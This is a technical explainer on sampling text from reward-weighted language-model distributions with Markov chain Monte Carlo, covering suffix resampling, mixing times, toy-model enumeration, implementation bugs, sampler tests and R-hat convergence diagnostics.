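# Judging convergence and distance to the target when sampling text with Markov chain Monte Carlo

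## What does convergence mean for a chain of texts?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms for drawing samples from a probability distribution that nobody can sample from directly. The algorithm generates each sample by a random rule that depends only on the previous sample, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. With a suitable rule, the samples follow the distribution after enough steps. Physicists introduced the best-known version in the 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to text. Each sample is then a whole piece of writing, such as a translation or a worked answer to a mathematics problem, and the distribution is that of a language model, adjusted to favour texts with some wanted quality. If the user stops the chain too early, the texts come from some other distribution, even though they may look ordinary.

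### The target distribution

The language model at the start of all this is the base model. It works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x is p(y|x), the probability of the whole response. Sampling from p is easy: draw a token, append it, and repeat. The second ingredient is a reward r(y,x), a number that scores a finished response. It often comes from a second neural network that developers have trained on human preferences. The target distribution combines the two:

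π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(y,x)/β) / Z

The positive number β controls the reweighting, and a smaller β favours high-reward texts more strongly. The normalising constant Z is the sum of p(y|x)·exp(r(y,x)/β) over all possible texts y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The prompt x stays fixed during a run, so the formulas below omit it.

If a model can produce only three texts, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, then at β = 1 the weights are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Their sum Z is 2.154, so the target probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.5, the probability of C rises to 0.66. For a real model, Z has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025)Introduces a sampler for this target called QAlign. The paper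 chooses this target because it is also the optimum of the usual fine-tuning on human preferences, and a sampler can approach it one prompt at a time without changing the model's parameters.

A second target in this literature has no external reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y)^α with α above 1, so that texts already likely under the base model gain further weight. This is the same kind of target with the reward set to (α−1)·log p(y) and β set to 1, because the weight is then p(y)·p(y)^(α−1) = p(y)^α. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, instead use log p(y) as the reward, which gives α = 1 + 1/β, so an exponent of 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

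Ordinary low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises, needs no chain, but Karan and Du show that it does not sample from the power distribution. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, "ba" with 0.28 and "bb" with 0.28, and α is 2. The power distribution gives "ab" 55 percent. Low-temperature sampling gives it only 38 percent, because it squares the first-token probabilities, 0.44 for a and 0.56 for b, without accounting for the split of b's probability between two continuations.

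### One step of the chain

The samplers here use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the algorithm uses a proposal rule to draw a candidate based on the current sample, then accepts it with a probability chosen so that the chain samples from the target distribution in the long run. If the candidate is rejected, the chain keeps the current sample and counts it again. The algorithm needs the target distribution only up to a constant factor, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) explains in its preliminaries.

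For text, much depends on the proposal. Older samplers changed one word or token at a time, which rarely turns one good sentence into another good one. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, introduced suffix resampling for machine translation, and QAlign took it over. The sampler picks a position in the current text y uniformly at random, keeps everything before that position, and lets the base model write the rest afresh. This gives a candidate y′, which the chain accepts with probability

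min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|}

where |y| is the length of the text in tokens. Neither Z nor any base-model probability appears in it.

The general Metropolis–Hastings rule multiplies two ratios. The first, π(y′)/π(y), is how much more probable the candidate y′ is than the current text y under the target. Z cancels, which leaves exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · p(y′)/p(y). Because the two texts share the part before the cut, p(y′)/p(y) reduces to the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one, each given the shared beginning. The second ratio is the probability of proposing y from y′ divided by the probability of proposing y′ from y. To propose y′ from y, the sampler picks this cut with probability 1/|y| and the base model writes the new ending. To propose y from y′, it picks the same cut with probability 1/|y′| and the base model writes the old ending. The second ratio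 is therefore |y|/|y′| times the old ending's probability over the new one's. The ending probabilities cancel in the product, which leaves exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|.

In one example, the current text has 120 tokens and a reward of 1.2, β is 0.5, and the cut falls at token 40. The base model writes a new ending that brings the text to 100 tokens, and the reward model scores it 0.9. The reward factor is exp(−0.3/0.5) = 0.549 and the length factor is 120/100 = 1.2, so the chain accepts the new text with probability 0.66. The length factor is needed because the chain cuts at position 40 with probability 1/120 in the longer text but 1/100 in the shorter one. Without this correction, the chain would propose the reverse move too often.

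The cancellation holds only when the proposal model is the same as the base model in the target. Karan and Du sample new endings at a lower temperature, so they have to compute the probabilities of both endings. The length factor also applies only when the cut is chosen uniformly. For any way of choosing the cut, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (same main title as Karan and Du's paper), give the factor as the probability of choosing this cut in the candidate divided by the probability of choosing it in the current text.

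### Stationarity, distance and mixing time

A distribution is stationary for a chain if, when the current text follows it, the next text does too. Metropolis–Hastings ensures this by satisfying a stronger condition, detailed balance, which requires the flow of probability from y to y′ to equal the flow back. In the example above, the return move has an acceptance probability of 1, since exp(0.6)·100/120 exceeds 1. The two flows match because, after allowing for the endings, 0.66/120 on the way out and 0.549/100 on the way back are both about 0.0055.

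Two further conditions make the stationary distribution unique and make the chain converge to it from any starting text. The chain must be able to get from any text to any other (irreducibility), and it must not go round in a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). Suffix resampling meets both conditions, as Faria and colleagues argue, because a cut at the beginning lets the base model write any text.

Two measures of distance between distributions are common in this field. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the log of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. In the three-text example, the TV between base model and target is 0.32.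 KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and is 0.27 from base to target and 0.30 from target to base. A chain that starts from a base-model draw, as QAlign's does, begins at these distances.

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain is within a stated TV of its stationary distribution, whatever text it started from. It can be long for suffix resampling because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, a proof's strategy may be fixed early, and a uniformly chosen cut reopens that choice only if it falls early enough. Suppose the choice comes at token 20 of 1,000, so that 2 percent of cuts reach it and the rest rewrite only later parts of the proof. Suppose also that the target gives each of two strategies half the probability, that the base model picks either with equal chance when it rewrites from there, and that the chain accepts every such rewrite. A chain that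 starts with one strategy has that same strategy after n steps with probability ½ + ½·0.98^n. Its TV from the target is then at least ½·0.98^n, which is 0.18 after 50 steps and falls below 0.01 only at step 194.

Early texts still reflect where the chain started, so users commonly discard some of them. This is called burn-in, and the QUEST pseudocode has a setting for it. Burn-in does not speed up the chain. In the proof example, after a burn-in of 50 steps, the first text kept still comes from a distribution at least 0.18 away from the target.

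### Three questions that go by one name

The word "converged" covers three separate claims. The first is that the chain's stationary distribution is the intended one. This depends on the rule and the code, and running the chain longer cannot fix a mistake in either. If the software generates endings at temperature 0.8 but still uses the acceptance formula above, the chain settles on a target whose base model is the temperature-0.8 version. QUEST describes two targets. Its main experiments use exp(r/β) alone, and an appendix gives the derivation for the combined target, which also includes the base model. The two targets need different acceptance rules, and a sampler with the wrong one will run without raising an error.

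Faria and Smith correctly state that the chain repeats its current text after a rejection, but they also write that the procedure returns the set of accepted samples, and the QUEST pseudocode adds a text to its list only on acceptance. Taken literally, this changes the distribution of the returned texts. Suppose the target gives one text probability 0.8 and another 0.2, and the sampler always proposes the text it is not currently on. It leaves the first text with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 1. The chain, with repeats, spends 80 percent of its time on the first text, but the list of accepted texts alternates between the two, so each makes up half of it. An implementation that keeps the repeats avoids the problem.

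The second claim is that the chain is close to its stationary distribution by the time the user collects texts from it. This depends on the mixing time and the starting points, and the usual check is R-hat, a statistic that compares several chains with one another. The third claim is that the run is long enough for averages to be precise. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) links these two claims to different phases of the run. The warmup reduces the bias caused by a poor start and also tunes the sampler, while the sampling phase mainly reduces variance. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) ties the number of iterations for a final model to the accuracy its user wants for the quantities of interest.

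Either of the second and third claims can hold without the other. Ten thousand chains of one step each give an average reward with a tiny standard error, but that average describes a distribution still close to the base model. A single text from a chain that has mixed is a fair draw from the target, but it is useless for estimating how often the target gives a particular answer. Karan and Du return one text per run, so only the first two claims matter for their method. QAlign chooses its final answer to a mathematics problem by majority vote over the chain's texts, so the third claim matters too. If the leading answer has a probability of 55 percent under the target, its share of the votes among 100 independent texts has a standard error of 5 points, and it falls short of half the votes roughly one time in six. Successive texts in a chain share their beginnings, so the chain's effective sample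 size, the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error, is smaller than its number of texts.

### What an unknown Z hides

Z cancels from every step because a step compares two texts only. Distance from the target is a different sort of quantity, since it depends on how probability is spread over all texts at once, and there Z comes back. For any distribution q over texts,

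KL(q‖π) = log Z − [average of r/β under q − KL(q‖p)]

Tomihari and Sato derive this for the power distribution, and the same algebra works for any reward. The bracket measures how well q trades reward against departure from the base model. In the three-text example, with q equal to the base model, the bracket is 0.50 and log Z is 0.77, which gives the divergence of 0.27 found above. If another sampler raises the bracket to 0.70, we know without Z that it is closer to the target by 0.20. The remaining divergence does depend on Z. It is 0.07 if log Z is 0.77, but would be 1.30 if log Z were 2. For a chain, q is the distribution of its text after a given number of steps. The KL term inside the bracket then also has no usable formula, because the probability of a text under q is a sum over all the routes by which the chain could have reached it.

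Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, but estimating it from a sample of base-model draws can give a poor estimate. Suppose all texts have the same length and reward 0, except for a small group that the base model writes once in 100,000 times and for which r/β is 12. The group adds about 1.63 to a Z that would otherwise be 1, so it holds 62 percent of the target's probability. A thousand base-model draws will miss the group 99 times in 100, and the estimate of Z will then be exactly 1. A chain of a thousand steps does no better. Until it reaches the group, its acceptance probabilities are the same as if the group had no special reward, so the acceptance rate is 100 percent and the average reward is steady at 0, while the TV from the target is about 0.6.

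The convergence theorem holds for this chain. Faria and Smith use it to argue that QAlign converges from any starting distribution. Karan and Du invoke it "for large enough n", where n is the number of steps, but warn that the number needed can grow exponentially when the proposal or the starting point is poor, a danger they consider worse for long texts. The theorem applies to fast and slow chains alike and does not specify how large n must be. In the example, the chain needs at least 50,000 steps for a 50% chance of finding the group, so a user who stops at 1,000 collects texts from the wrong distribution even though the algorithm is convergent.

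## What can be checked exactly on a model small enough to enumerate?

If a model can produce only a few dozen texts, a computer can calculate everything that the user of a sampler would otherwise have to estimate. It lists every text and calculates Z and the target, as in the earlier three-text example. It then fills in the transition matrix, where each entry is the probability that one step takes the chain from the row's text to the column's text. Multiplying the starting distribution by this matrix once per step gives the exact distribution after any number of steps. The user can then plot the TV from the target against the number of steps without sampling noise.

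The eigenvalues of the transition matrix determine how fast the chain converges. When the chain satisfies detailed balance, they are real numbers between −1 and 1, and the largest is 1. The difference between the current distribution and the stationary one is a sum of patterns, one for each remaining eigenvalue, and every step multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue. The pattern that lasts longest has the remaining eigenvalue λ with the largest absolute value, usually called the second eigenvalue. The relaxation time, 1/(1−|λ|), is roughly the number of steps that pattern takes to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

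Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as the vocabulary and text length grow. Ten possible tokens and a length of six already give a million texts and a transition matrix with 10^12 entries.

### A model with four texts

Suppose a model generates exactly two tokens, each `a` or `b`. The first token is `a` 90 percent of the time, and the second repeats the first 90 percent of the time. The base probabilities are then 0.81 for `aa`, 0.09 for `ab`, 0.01 for `ba` and 0.09 for `bb`. A reward multiplies the weight of `bb` by 9 and leaves the others unchanged, so Z is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.72. The target probabilities are 0.471, 0.052, 0.006 and 0.471, and the TV between the base model and the target is 0.38.

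Suffix resampling cuts at the first or second token with equal chance. The chain accepts every proposal except a departure from bb, which it accepts one time in nine. To get from aa to bb, the cut must fall at the first token and the model must then write bb, which has probability ½·0.09 = 0.045. The way back has probability ½·0.81·(1/9), also 0.045, as detailed balance requires of two texts with equal target probability. The whole matrix is:

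| From | to aa | to ab | to ba | to bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| ab | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| ba | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.495 |
| bb | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.944 |

Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.899, 0.049 and 0, so the relaxation time is 9.9 steps.

Now let the model start with b only once in 1,000 times, and raise the multiplier from 9 to 999 to keep the two halves balanced. Z becomes 1.90 and the target hardly changes, with 0.474 each for aa and bb. The second eigenvalue, however, rises to 0.999 and the relaxation time to 1,000 steps. For chains that start from a base-model draw, the TV from the target falls as follows:

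| Steps | b starts 1 text in 10 | b starts 1 text in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.468 |
| 35 | 0.009 | 0.456 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.428 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.174 |
| 4,000 | practically 0 | 0.009 |

Both models have four texts, the same sampler and nearly the same target, but the slower chain has a probability of 0.0005 per step of leaving the texts that start with "a". A 100-step run that starts among them therefore has a 95 percent chance of staying there throughout.

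A standard theorem bounds the mixing time in terms of the relaxation time T. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) quotes it for its own analysis. For a TV of ε, the mixing time lies between (T−1)·ln(1/(2ε)) and T·ln(1/(ε·π_min)), where π_min is the target probability of the least likely text. For the faster model and a TV of 0.01, the bounds are 35 and 97 steps. The true mixing time, computed from the matrix, is 38 steps, and the worst starting point is bb.

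### A sampler that levels off in the wrong place

Du and colleagues used enumeration to examine other groups' published text samplers. These samplers work with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in a language model, and use gradients to find directions in that space that make a text more probable. The toy model generates five tokens, each −1 or +1, so it has 32 possible texts. The five positions form a ring, and the weight of a text is exp(0.42·s), where s is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. Physicists call this an Ising model. Each of the two texts with no disagreements has a target probability of 16.5 percent, each of the twenty with two disagreements has 3.1 percent, and each of the ten with four disagreements has 0.6 percent.

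MuCoLa, a 2022 sampler with no acceptance step, moves the vectors of all the tokens along the gradient, adds random noise, and replaces each result with the nearest token. Du and colleagues wrote out its transition matrix for the toy model and calculated the stationary distribution at a range of step sizes. The distribution was fairly close to the target at some step sizes but never matched it. At 1.5, the step size they used afterwards, the published update rule gives the two constant texts a combined probability of 22 percent instead of 33, and the TV from the target is 0.11. For COLD, also from 2022, they estimated the limiting distribution from a million samples, and it was very different from the target. COLD runs in the continuous space as though every point in it were a text.

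They then ran five samplers on the toy model and tracked the TV between the target and the share of steps each chain had spent on each text. The samplers were MuCoLa, the classic Metropolis algorithm, SVS (a 2023 sampler that can move a long distance in one step) and two new ones, p-NCG and GwL, which use gradients to propose tokens and then apply a Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step. They chose the step sizes by grid search. SVS, Metropolis, p-NCG and GwL all approached the target, with SVS doing best and the other three about equal. The TV for MuCoLa fell and then levelled off above zero, as expected from the matrix calculation.

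Curves like these have a noise floor that the matrix method avoids. In this toy model, a thousand independent draws from the target would have an average TV of about 0.06, and ten thousand would have about 0.02. With only a few hundred draws, a bias of 0.11 would be hard to tell from noise.

An acceptance step would correct MuCoLa in principle, but it needs the probability that the noisy vector lands nearest to a given token, which is an integral over a region of the embedding space. With two tokens on a line, the integral is the area under the tail of a bell curve. Du and colleagues found that current integration methods can barely handle more than 100 dimensions, while the embeddings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, have around a thousand. Smaller steps do not help much either. For p-NCG without its acceptance step, on Ising-type targets, they prove that the bias vanishes as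 the step size α goes to zero but that the mixing time grows exponentially in 1/α.

### Catching a wrong limit at full size

GPT-2 has too many possible texts to list, but ordinary sampling gives exact draws from its distribution. Du and colleagues used GPT-2 as the target, estimated the average of −log p(y) from 2,000 ordinary samples, and compared the chains with that average. The p-NCG and GwL chains reached it quickly. MuCoLa moved towards lower values at first but did not settle at the right level. A correct chain that mixes slowly could equally have produced this plot, but the toy calculation made bias the more likely explanation.

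To tell an error from slow mixing, the user can start the chain with an exact draw from the target. If the chain has the right stationary distribution, every later state also follows that distribution, however slowly the chain mixes, so any drift from it must come from an error in the rule or the code. For suffix resampling, setting the reward to a constant makes the base model the target, and the user can then sample as many exact starting texts as needed from the base model.

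Some samplers have no stated target. A masked language model, such as BERT, fills in a blank using the tokens on both sides of it. Repeatedly blanking out a random position and letting the model refill it produces a Markov chain. If some distribution π over whole texts had conditional probabilities exactly equal to the model's fill-in probabilities, π would be the chain's stationary distribution. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) devised the rectangle test to check whether such a π exists.

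The test takes two positions in a text, say the words "red" and "wine", and a replacement for each, "white" and "rice". If π exists, the ratio of the model's probabilities for "white" and "red" next to "wine" equals π(white wine)/π(red wine). Multiplying this by the ratio for "rice" and "wine" next to "white" gives π(white rice)/π(red wine). Changing the noun first must give the same result, because it connects the same two texts. If changing the colour first gives 0.5·1 = 0.5 and changing the noun first gives 0.2·6 = 1.2, the discrepancy δ is ln 0.5 − ln 1.2 = −0.88. Since δ is not zero, no distribution has these conditional probabilities.

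Sana and colleagues tested 300 random rectangles on each of five masked models, taking replacement words from the model's 50 most likely predictions. The mean size of δ was 0.64 for BERT-base, 0.80 for BERT-large, 0.71 and 0.74 for two sizes of RoBERTa, and 0.75 for ModernBERT. When δ is 0.7, the two routes give relative probabilities for the same pair of texts that differ by a factor of two. For GPT-2, δ was exactly 0, as it must be, because the model assigns a probability to every whole text and the ratios cancel along both routes. This confirms the arithmetic of the test but doesn't show whether a sampler for GPT-2 is sound.

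The chain on a masked model converges because every token has some probability in every context, but nobody can write down the distribution it converges to. Its speed of convergence depends strongly on temperature, which the later section on mixing times covers. The chain also fails detailed balance for every distribution, because going round the rectangle in one direction is e^δ times as probable as going round in the other, and detailed balance would make the two equal. The remedy is to define an explicit target and use the masked model only as a proposal, corrected by a Metropolis–Hastings step. Du and colleagues note that this can work well because the fill-in probabilities closely approximate the true conditional probabilities.

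### Coding errors that change the target

A sampler that is correct on paper can still converge to the wrong distribution when implemented. Three mistakes are easy to make with suffix resampling, and each produces a limiting distribution with a simple formula.

Text-generation software often truncates, dropping unlikely tokens at each position and dividing their probability among the rest. If the sampler generates its new endings this way but keeps the acceptance formula for the full base model, the truncated model replaces the base model in the target, as in the earlier temperature example, and texts that contain a dropped token get probability zero. Using the truncated probabilities in the acceptance ratio restores the right proportions among the remaining texts, but the chain still cannot generate the missing ones. In the first four-text model, a common setting that keeps the most likely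 tokens up to a total of 90 percent leaves a single token at each position. The sampler then always proposes and accepts aa, so its output distribution is at a TV of 0.53 from the target.

Leaving out the length ratio |y|/|y′| has a subtler effect, which is that the chain satisfies detailed balance for π(y)·|y| instead of π(y). A text of 200 tokens then gets twice the weight it should relative to a text of 100. If the target divides its probability equally between these two lengths, the chain converges to one third for 100 tokens and two thirds for 200. This mistake doesn't show up in the four-text model or the ring of five tokens, because all their texts have the same length and the ratio is always 1.

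The third mistake, also described in the previous section, is to save a text only when the chain accepts it. Detailed balance implies that the saved texts follow π(y)·a(y), rescaled to sum to 1, where a(y) is the chance that the chain accepts its next proposal when it is at y. In the first four-text model, a(y) is 1 for aa, ab and ba. At bb it is 0.55, because 49.5 percent of proposals are bb again and the chain accepts a ninth of the others. As a result, bb makes up 33 percent of the saved texts instead of 47, a TV of 0.14. High-reward texts are generally the most underrepresented, because the chain rejects proposals most often when it is at one of them.

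### Tests for sampler code

Grosse and Duvenaud (2014), in *Testing MCMC code*, recommend first testing identities that must hold exactly. Their example is a sampler that redraws one variable at a time from a conditional distribution. For any two values of the variable, the ratio of the conditional probabilities must equal the ratio of the joint probabilities, and a test on random values can confirm this to ten decimal places. When they deliberately changed 0.5 to 0.51 in one formula, only that formula's test failed.

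The same idea works for suffix resampling on a model of any size. The tester takes a random pair of texts that share a beginning, scores both in full, and multiplies the ratio of their target weights by the ratio of the two proposal probabilities. The tester then compares the result with the acceptance ratio in the code. Z cancels, so this requires no enumeration. The check catches a missing length ratio unless the tester made the same mistake, but it doesn't catch truncation, because it compares scores and uses no generated text.

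Errors in generation show up in tests that run the whole sampler. Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, introduced the best-known one and used it to correct errors in two published articles. It applies to Bayesian models, which have a prior distribution for unknown parameters and a rule for generating data from them. The test generates parameters and data together in two ways. The first draws the parameters from the prior and then the data from the parameters. The second starts with such a pair and alternates between a step of the sampler under test, which draws parameters given the data, and a fresh draw of the data given the parameters. If the sampler is correct, both ways give the same joint distribution, so the average of any function of the parameters and data should agree.

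Alternating between generating data and running the sampler magnifies small errors. Mistyping a constant as 0.51 makes a variance about 2 percent too large. The next data set reflects this larger variance, the next sampler step adds another 2 percent, and Grosse and Duvenaud show the variance growing out of control. The test doesn't show where the mistake is, so they advise passing the exact checks first.

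Faria and Smith interpret their target in a way that fits this scheme. The base model is the prior, and the probability that a person approves of text y is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Dividing exp(r(y)/β) by its largest possible value gives a proper probability. The test then draws a text from the base model, draws the person's verdict on it, and alternates between sampler steps given the verdict and a new verdict given the text. The sampler must also handle disapproval, whose weight is one minus the approval probability. In the first four-text model, the person always approves of bb and approves of the others one time in nine, so the overall approval rate is 19 percent. With a sharp reward, approval may be so rare that the test hardly ever runs the sampler on its real target. In the previous section's example of a rare group with r/β = 12, approval would occur less than twice in 100,000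 draws. A larger β avoids this problem and tests the same code.

Successive states in the alternating chain are dependent, so it is hard to judge how large a difference is suspicious. Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, used a slowly mixing sampler for two normally distributed variables and tests designed to reject a correct sampler 1 percent of the time. Their version of Geweke's test, with all its statistics combined, rejected two correct samplers 52 and 44 percent of the time. Their alternative starts each run from a new exact draw of parameters and data, takes a few sampler steps, and keeps only the last state. It then compares many such states with fresh exact draws. Its false alarm rate was 1 percent or just below.

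Tjelmeland and Kvaløy (2025), in *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler*, compare the first and last states of each run. Under detailed balance, a run that begins with an exact draw is as probable backwards as forwards, so swapping its first and last states leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The test calculates a statistic from all the pairs of states, recalculates it many times after swapping the states in randomly chosen pairs, and finds how often the recalculated value is at least as large as the original. They trusted the chain and used it to test the source of the supposedly exact draws, a sampler published in 2013 on which several later methods depend. Their results clearly show that the sampler does not draw from the distribution its author specified.

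With text, by contrast, the base-model draws are exact and the chain is in question. Suppose the reward is constant, the base model's first token determines whether a text has 100 or 200 tokens, with equal chances, and the code omits the length ratio. After one step, the share of long texts has risen only from 50 to 50.1 percent. After 100 steps it is 58.8 percent, and with 1,000 pairs the difference is about 5.5 standard errors. The number of steps doesn't affect the false alarm rate, but a test with very short runs would miss this error.

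Rank tests check individual runs more closely. Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed a forerunner in 2006. Their method draws a parameter from the prior, generates data from it, runs the sampler on the data, and records where the original parameter falls among the sampled values. Over many repetitions, it should be equally likely to fall anywhere. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts et al., 2018) made this more rigorous by using ranks, but its version needs independent samples, so a chain must be heavily thinned. Gandy and Scott removed that requirement by placing the exact draw at a random position in a sequence of, say, ten states and running the chain outwards from it in both directions. Under detailed balance, the rank of the exact draw is then uniform however strongly the states depend on one another.

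In their experiment, the rank test detected all three deliberate errors every time. The comparison with fresh draws missed the one in which the sampler cut off half of each conditional distribution at random, because the errors cancelled out on average. However, the rank test also rejected a correct sampler 77 percent of the time, because that sampler updated its variables in a fixed order and so did not satisfy detailed balance.

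An error closely resembling the missing length ratio occurred in a sampler published in 1999 for signals made up of an unknown number k of waves. Some of the sampler's steps add or remove a wave. Its acceptance ratio lacked a factor of k+1, which made it favour signals with fewer waves. According to the *Note on the computation of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for Birth-or-Death moves* (2011), the mistake went uncorrected for 12 years and recurred in 14 further papers, partly because wrong analyses can give reasonable-looking results. Gandy and Scott's comparison with fresh draws rejects the faulty sampler with a p-value of about one in a million, and their rank test rejects it with a p-value of 2·10^−173. The corrected sampler passes both tests.

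Tests like these examine the steps of the chain, so a program that makes correct steps but drops the repeats from its output will pass. To catch that error, the tester has to check the list the program returns. The tests also don't show whether the chain has mixed, as *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) points out.

### From the toy to long texts

A toy model is most useful for refuting a claim. If a sampler is supposed to converge to any target of a given kind, one counterexample with 32 texts disproves the claim, so MuCoLa's failure there does not need to be repeated on GPT-2. Success on a toy model is much weaker evidence. SVS, which did best in the toy comparison, assumes that the regions of the embedding space around different tokens have equal volume. This is true for two symmetrical tokens, but Du and colleagues point out that it is false for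 real language models, so SVS also converges to the wrong distribution on those.

Grosse and Duvenaud warn that faulty algorithms may work on small test problems and fail completely on large ones. The small model therefore needs whatever features could go wrong at full size. For suffix resampling, the test needs texts of different lengths, a token that ends the text, and the same generation settings and acceptance code as the real run, with only the model replaced.

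Of the results from a small model, those about speed transfer least well to a real one. Metropolis kept up with the gradient samplers on 32 texts, but Du and colleagues attribute this partly to the toy's size and expect its acceptance rate to be near zero with a real vocabulary. The theorem that gave bounds of 35 and 97 steps is also of little help with a real model. A text of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 10^−5, has a target probability so small that the upper bound exceeds 5,000 relaxation times, and the relaxation time itself is unknown because the transition matrix is too large to write out.

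Enumeration can still show how the relaxation time grows with the size of the model. If the first four-text model is extended to n tokens and the reward multiplies the weight of every text that starts with b by 9, only a cut at the first token can move the chain between texts that start with b and texts that don't. The relaxation time is then exactly 5n steps, which is 10 steps for two tokens and 2,500 for 500. If the base model starts only 1 in 1,000 texts with b and the multiplier is 999, the relaxation time is 500n steps, or 250,000 for 500 tokens. Using such a formula on a real prompt would require knowing which early choices matter to the reward and how often the base model makes them.

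## Do independent chains agree on reward and other summaries?

A full-size model can generate too many texts for its user to compute a transition matrix, but the user can still run the sampler several times on the same prompt, with different starting texts and random numbers. If the chains are all close to their stationary distribution and long enough, they will give roughly the same average reward, average length and share of each answer. R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, measures how far the chains are from agreeing.

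### Two estimates of one variance

R-hat applies to one summary function at a time, meaning any number computed from a text. Take the reward as an example, and suppose that M chains each supply N texts after burn-in. The within-chain variance W is the variance of the reward inside each chain, averaged over the chains. The between-chain variance V is the variance of the M chain means:

V = [sum over chains of (chain mean − overall mean)²] / (M − 1)

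If the texts were independent draws from a target with reward variance σ², W would average σ² and V would average σ²/N. The combination (N−1)/N · W + V would therefore also average σ². R-hat is the square root of the ratio of these two estimates:

R-hat = √{ [(N−1)/N · W + V] / W }

Before convergence, a chain that has explored only part of the distribution varies too little, so W is too low. If the chains also started further apart than typical texts from the target, their means are still too far apart and the numerator is too high. As the influence of the starting texts fades and each chain covers the whole distribution, R-hat falls towards 1.

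Suppose four chains of 1,000 texts each have a within-chain reward variance of 1, and their mean rewards are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 4.0. The overall mean is 2.5, and the squared deviations are 0.25, 0.16, 0.36 and 2.25. Their sum, 3.02, divided by 3 gives V = 1.007. The numerator is 0.999 + 1.007 = 2.006, so R-hat is √2.006, or about 1.42. Without the fourth chain, R-hat would be 1.004, but this doesn't justify discarding that chain, because R-hat does not identify which chains are wrong. The fourth may be the only one to have found the high-reward texts that hold most of the target's probability.

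The calculation needs only the chains' output, not Z or the target probability of any text, so it works for every sampler in the earlier sections. For the same reason, it cannot detect that the chains are sampling from the wrong target. Four MuCoLa chains would agree with one another at the biased level that Du and colleagues found, and four suffix-resampling chains whose code omits the length ratio would also agree with one another. Agreement can mislead even when the sampler is correct. In an example from the textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), R-hat was high when the chains explored different parts of a two-part target, but it settled below the usual thresholds when all of them happened to explore the same part.

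### Split chains, ranks and the 1.01 threshold

Chains can also agree while all of them are still moving. Suppose the average reward in each of four chains climbs steadily from 1 to 3 during the run, with random variation of variance 1 around this trend. All four chain means are 2, so V is zero and R-hat is 1.00. To catch this, the split version of R-hat, now standard, cuts every chain in half and treats the halves as eight chains. The first halves average 1.5 and the second halves 2.5, which raises R-hat to 1.12. Splitting matters for text because a chain that starts from a base-model draw usually begins at a low reward and climbs.

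Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found two more weaknesses in R-hat. One is that it depends on means and variances, so a few extreme values can inflate W and hide a real difference between chains. To fix this, they pool the draws from all chains, replace each value by its rank, and convert the ranks to the corresponding quantiles of a normal distribution. Tied values share their average rank. After this step, the reward r and the weight exp(r/β) give the same R-hat, although the average of exp(r/β) may depend on a few texts.

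Split R-hat's other weakness is that it can miss differences in spread. It stays near 1 if one chain has the same mean as the others but only a third of their variance, for instance because it circulates among a few similar texts. Vehtari and colleagues detect this by folding the values, or replacing each with its distance from the pooled median, and calculating R-hat again. They report the larger of the two results. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) goes further and computes R-hat for whether the summary is below a cut-off, at every possible cut-off.

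Gelman and Rubin's original threshold was 1.1. They expected W to grow and V to shrink steadily during a run, so that R-hat would show how much the estimated spread could still fall. At 1.1, it seemed unlikely to fall much further. In practice, V can fall and then rise again if the chains first move together towards the centre of the distribution and spread out later. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can drop below 1.1 well before convergence, but that it drops below 1.01 too early much less often.

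In their simulations with one of four chains shifted, a threshold of 1.01 detects a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, while 1.1 detects only shifts of at least a full standard deviation. When all chains share a trend, 1.01 detects it if it accounts for at least 2 percent of the variance, compared with 30 percent for 1.1. The difference matters for a majority vote over answers. Suppose three chains give the leading answer in half their texts and the fourth gives it in 90 percent. Split R-hat for that answer, coded as 0 or 1, is 1.08, which passes the old threshold of 1.1. The new threshold of 1.01 flags the discrepancy once the fourth chain's share exceeds about 65 percent.

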